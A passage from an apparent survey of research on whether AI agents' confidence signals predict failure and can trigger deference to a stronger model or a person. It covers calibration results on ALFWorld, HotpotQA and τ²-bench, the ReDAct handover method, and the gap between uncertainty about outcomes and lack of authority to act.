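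|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.209 | 0.293 | 0.650 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.549 | 0.008 | 0.498 | below 0.001 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.193 | 0.662 | 0.093 |
| Step number only | 0.755 | 0.021 | 0.768 | 0.009 |

Counting steps works well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. The models' stated forecasts did worse than step counts by every measure, and Llama's forecasts ranked the runs worse than chance. Llama's forecast chance of success averaged roughly 60 percent over the first ten steps and more than 80 percent over the last ten, although at most 17 percent of the runs that reached those last steps succeeded. Recalibration made its forecasts almost perfectly calibrated, but it did so by making them nearly constant at 11 percent. That makes them as useless for triggering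 deference as those of the always-confident Model A in the share-price example.

Results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, were more favorable to stated confidence. With Qwen2.5-32B and 300 questions, the forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference remained significant with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger commercial model. Gemini usually finished in two or three steps, so the step number carried almost no information. But Gemini's forecasts were too high at every step, with an average calibration error of 0.248, compared with 0.125 for Qwen.

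Averaging forecast error over a whole run can hide the errors that matter most when deciding whether to defer. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Applying the same recalibration to every step reduced the average error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Designers who use such forecasts therefore need to recalibrate early and late steps separately.

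In the ALFWorld runs, the models' confidence also gave little warning of their first mistake. In runs that contained a mistake, the first one came on average 35 percent of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20 percent for Llama, early enough for a mentor to help. Only 10 percent of these runs still succeeded for Qwen and 8 percent for Llama. Qwen's average confidence in the first wrong step was 86 percent, and Llama's was 84 percent. Llama was about as confident in an ordinary step, so a threshold on its confidence would not have singled out the mistake.

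Matsnev found another way that the length of a run can make confidence scores look informative. Multiplying GPT-5.1's confidences over each ALFWorld run predicted success with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the model's instructions. When Matsnev replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the AUROCs were still 0.92 to 0.94, because failing runs have more steps and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. Matsnev's formula takes a geometric mean, which would cancel most of this effect, so the results probably come from the plain product. Römer and colleagues saw the same pattern in robots, with scores that add up over a run. A trigger cannot use the full length of a run, because it is unknown until the run ends.

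### Signals in tool use

Customer-service tasks are a harder test because part of the uncertainty comes from the customer and the tools. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on two parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. They averaged each of three signals over a run and measured how well each average predicted whether the run succeeded.

| Agent and tasks | Token probabilities | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
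|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these AUROCs are not far above chance, and only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. Kimi succeeded in 96.5 percent of its telecom runs, so its figures there are based on very few failures.

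Oh and colleagues argue against averaging uncertainty across turns. If an agent is unsure which order a customer means and gets the order number by asking, it has handled its uncertainty well, but the initial doubt still raises the run's average. Conversely, an agent may stop asking because it has settled on a wrong assumption. On the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

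The agent's own probabilities are also a poor measure of how predictable the customer is. Oh and colleagues found that the probabilities the agent's model gave to the customer's messages differed markedly from those given by the model playing the customer.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran a broader comparison with five models on τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks and on a set of 200 tool-use tasks. The usefulness of token probabilities depended heavily on how they were combined across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.23 using the probability of the first action and 0.73 using the average over all actions. For GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, the order reversed, with 0.61 for the first action and 0.38 for the average. The margins of error are often around 0.1 or more, but a designer who copied the best rule from one model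 to another could still end up with a deference trigger that is worse than chance.

Repeating the whole task was often the best method. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task once normally and three more times with some randomness, then compared the runs. One score is the number of kinds of action that two runs share, divided by the number that occur in either. If the agent looks up an order, cancels it and pays a refund in one run, but only looks it up and cancels it in another, the score is 2/3. Another score is the share of repeated runs that a separate language model judged to have reached the same outcome as the original.

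These comparisons predict failure, but they would be difficult to use as a trigger for deference. An agent cannot pay a real refund four times to see whether it would do the same thing each time, so the designer needs a simulator or a way to undo every action. The scores are also available only after complete runs, but the agent must decide whether to defer before it pays. With three repetitions, the second score has only four possible values, so the designer has few thresholds to choose from.

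The alternative that took less compute was to show the model a transcript ending with its final action and ask whether the run had succeeded. In most of the settings, this was the strongest of the methods that took little compute. This finding seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ, and judging a nearly complete transcript is easier than forecasting success halfway through. A designer could run this check just before a payment, in time to stop the agent. No method was reliable for every model and every set of tasks.

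### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested a trigger that does change who acts. ReDAct uses a small, cheap model by default and a larger one as the mentor:

1. The small model reasons about the situation in writing, then proposes an action.
2. The system computes an uncertainty score from the token probabilities of the action.
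3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal.

They used only the action's tokens because these gave a better signal than the reasoning tokens. In 2,411 ALFWorld steps that another language model had labelled as correct or incorrect, the average negative log probability of the action tokens detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.616 for the reasoning tokens. To set the threshold, they ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the value that would have led to about five handovers per run.

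The table shows success rates over 400 runs in ALFWorld and 200 in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. The small model is Qwen3-80B and the mentor is GPT-5.2.

| Who acts | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

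In ALFWorld, the large model took about 15 percent of the steps, and the two models together did about as well as the large model alone. With Qwen3-480B as the large model instead, the runs cost $15 in total, compared with $52 when it took every step.

However, most of the improvement did not depend on the trigger. Random handovers account for 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained in ALFWorld and 7.5 of the 9.5 in MiniGrid. The remaining 3.8 and 2.0 points could be due to chance in any one comparison, but uncertainty-based handovers beat random ones in every combination of models that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried, which is stronger evidence that the trigger helps. In the coin game, by contrast, random requests for help beat the triggers based on action probabilities.

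The trigger fired mostly late in the ALFWorld runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing run goes on, so many of the handovers probably came after the original mistake. In ALFWorld, a strong mentor can often still find the right cupboard, but in customer service the mistake might be a refund that the agent has already paid, which may be harder to undo.

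Handovers also change the scores that follow them. After the large model acts, the small model continues from a situation it might never have reached alone, so the threshold no longer produces exactly the planned number of calls to the large model. The difference was small in these tests, and a designer could remove it by setting the threshold on runs that include the large model.

### What will happen and what is permitted

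All these signals concern what is true, what will work or what the user wants. An agent can be certain of all three and still not know whether it may act. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 400 euros. The agent knows that the payment tool works and that the request is clear, and every sampled answer is to pay. If the company requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 euros and nobody has told the agent, its uncertainty score will be low. Matsnev's second score would not help, because it measures whether the request lacks details, not whether the agent lacks authority.

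Benchmarks can blur this distinction. τ²-bench gives the agent written company rules and counts a run as a failure if it ends with the wrong changes in the company's records. A refund that breaks the rules and a refund to the wrong customer can therefore both count as failures, and a score that predicts failure does not show which kind to expect.

The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different mentors. A larger language model may be better at predicting whether a refund will go through, but it has no more authority to approve one than the small model has. The agent also cannot find out whether it has permission by trying, since a successful payment shows only that the tool allowed it. A designer who knows which actions need approval can list them and require a person's consent every time, whatever the uncertainty score. The score is then used only for doubts about facts and outcomes,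 and it cannot be expected to flag actions that need approval but are missing from the list.
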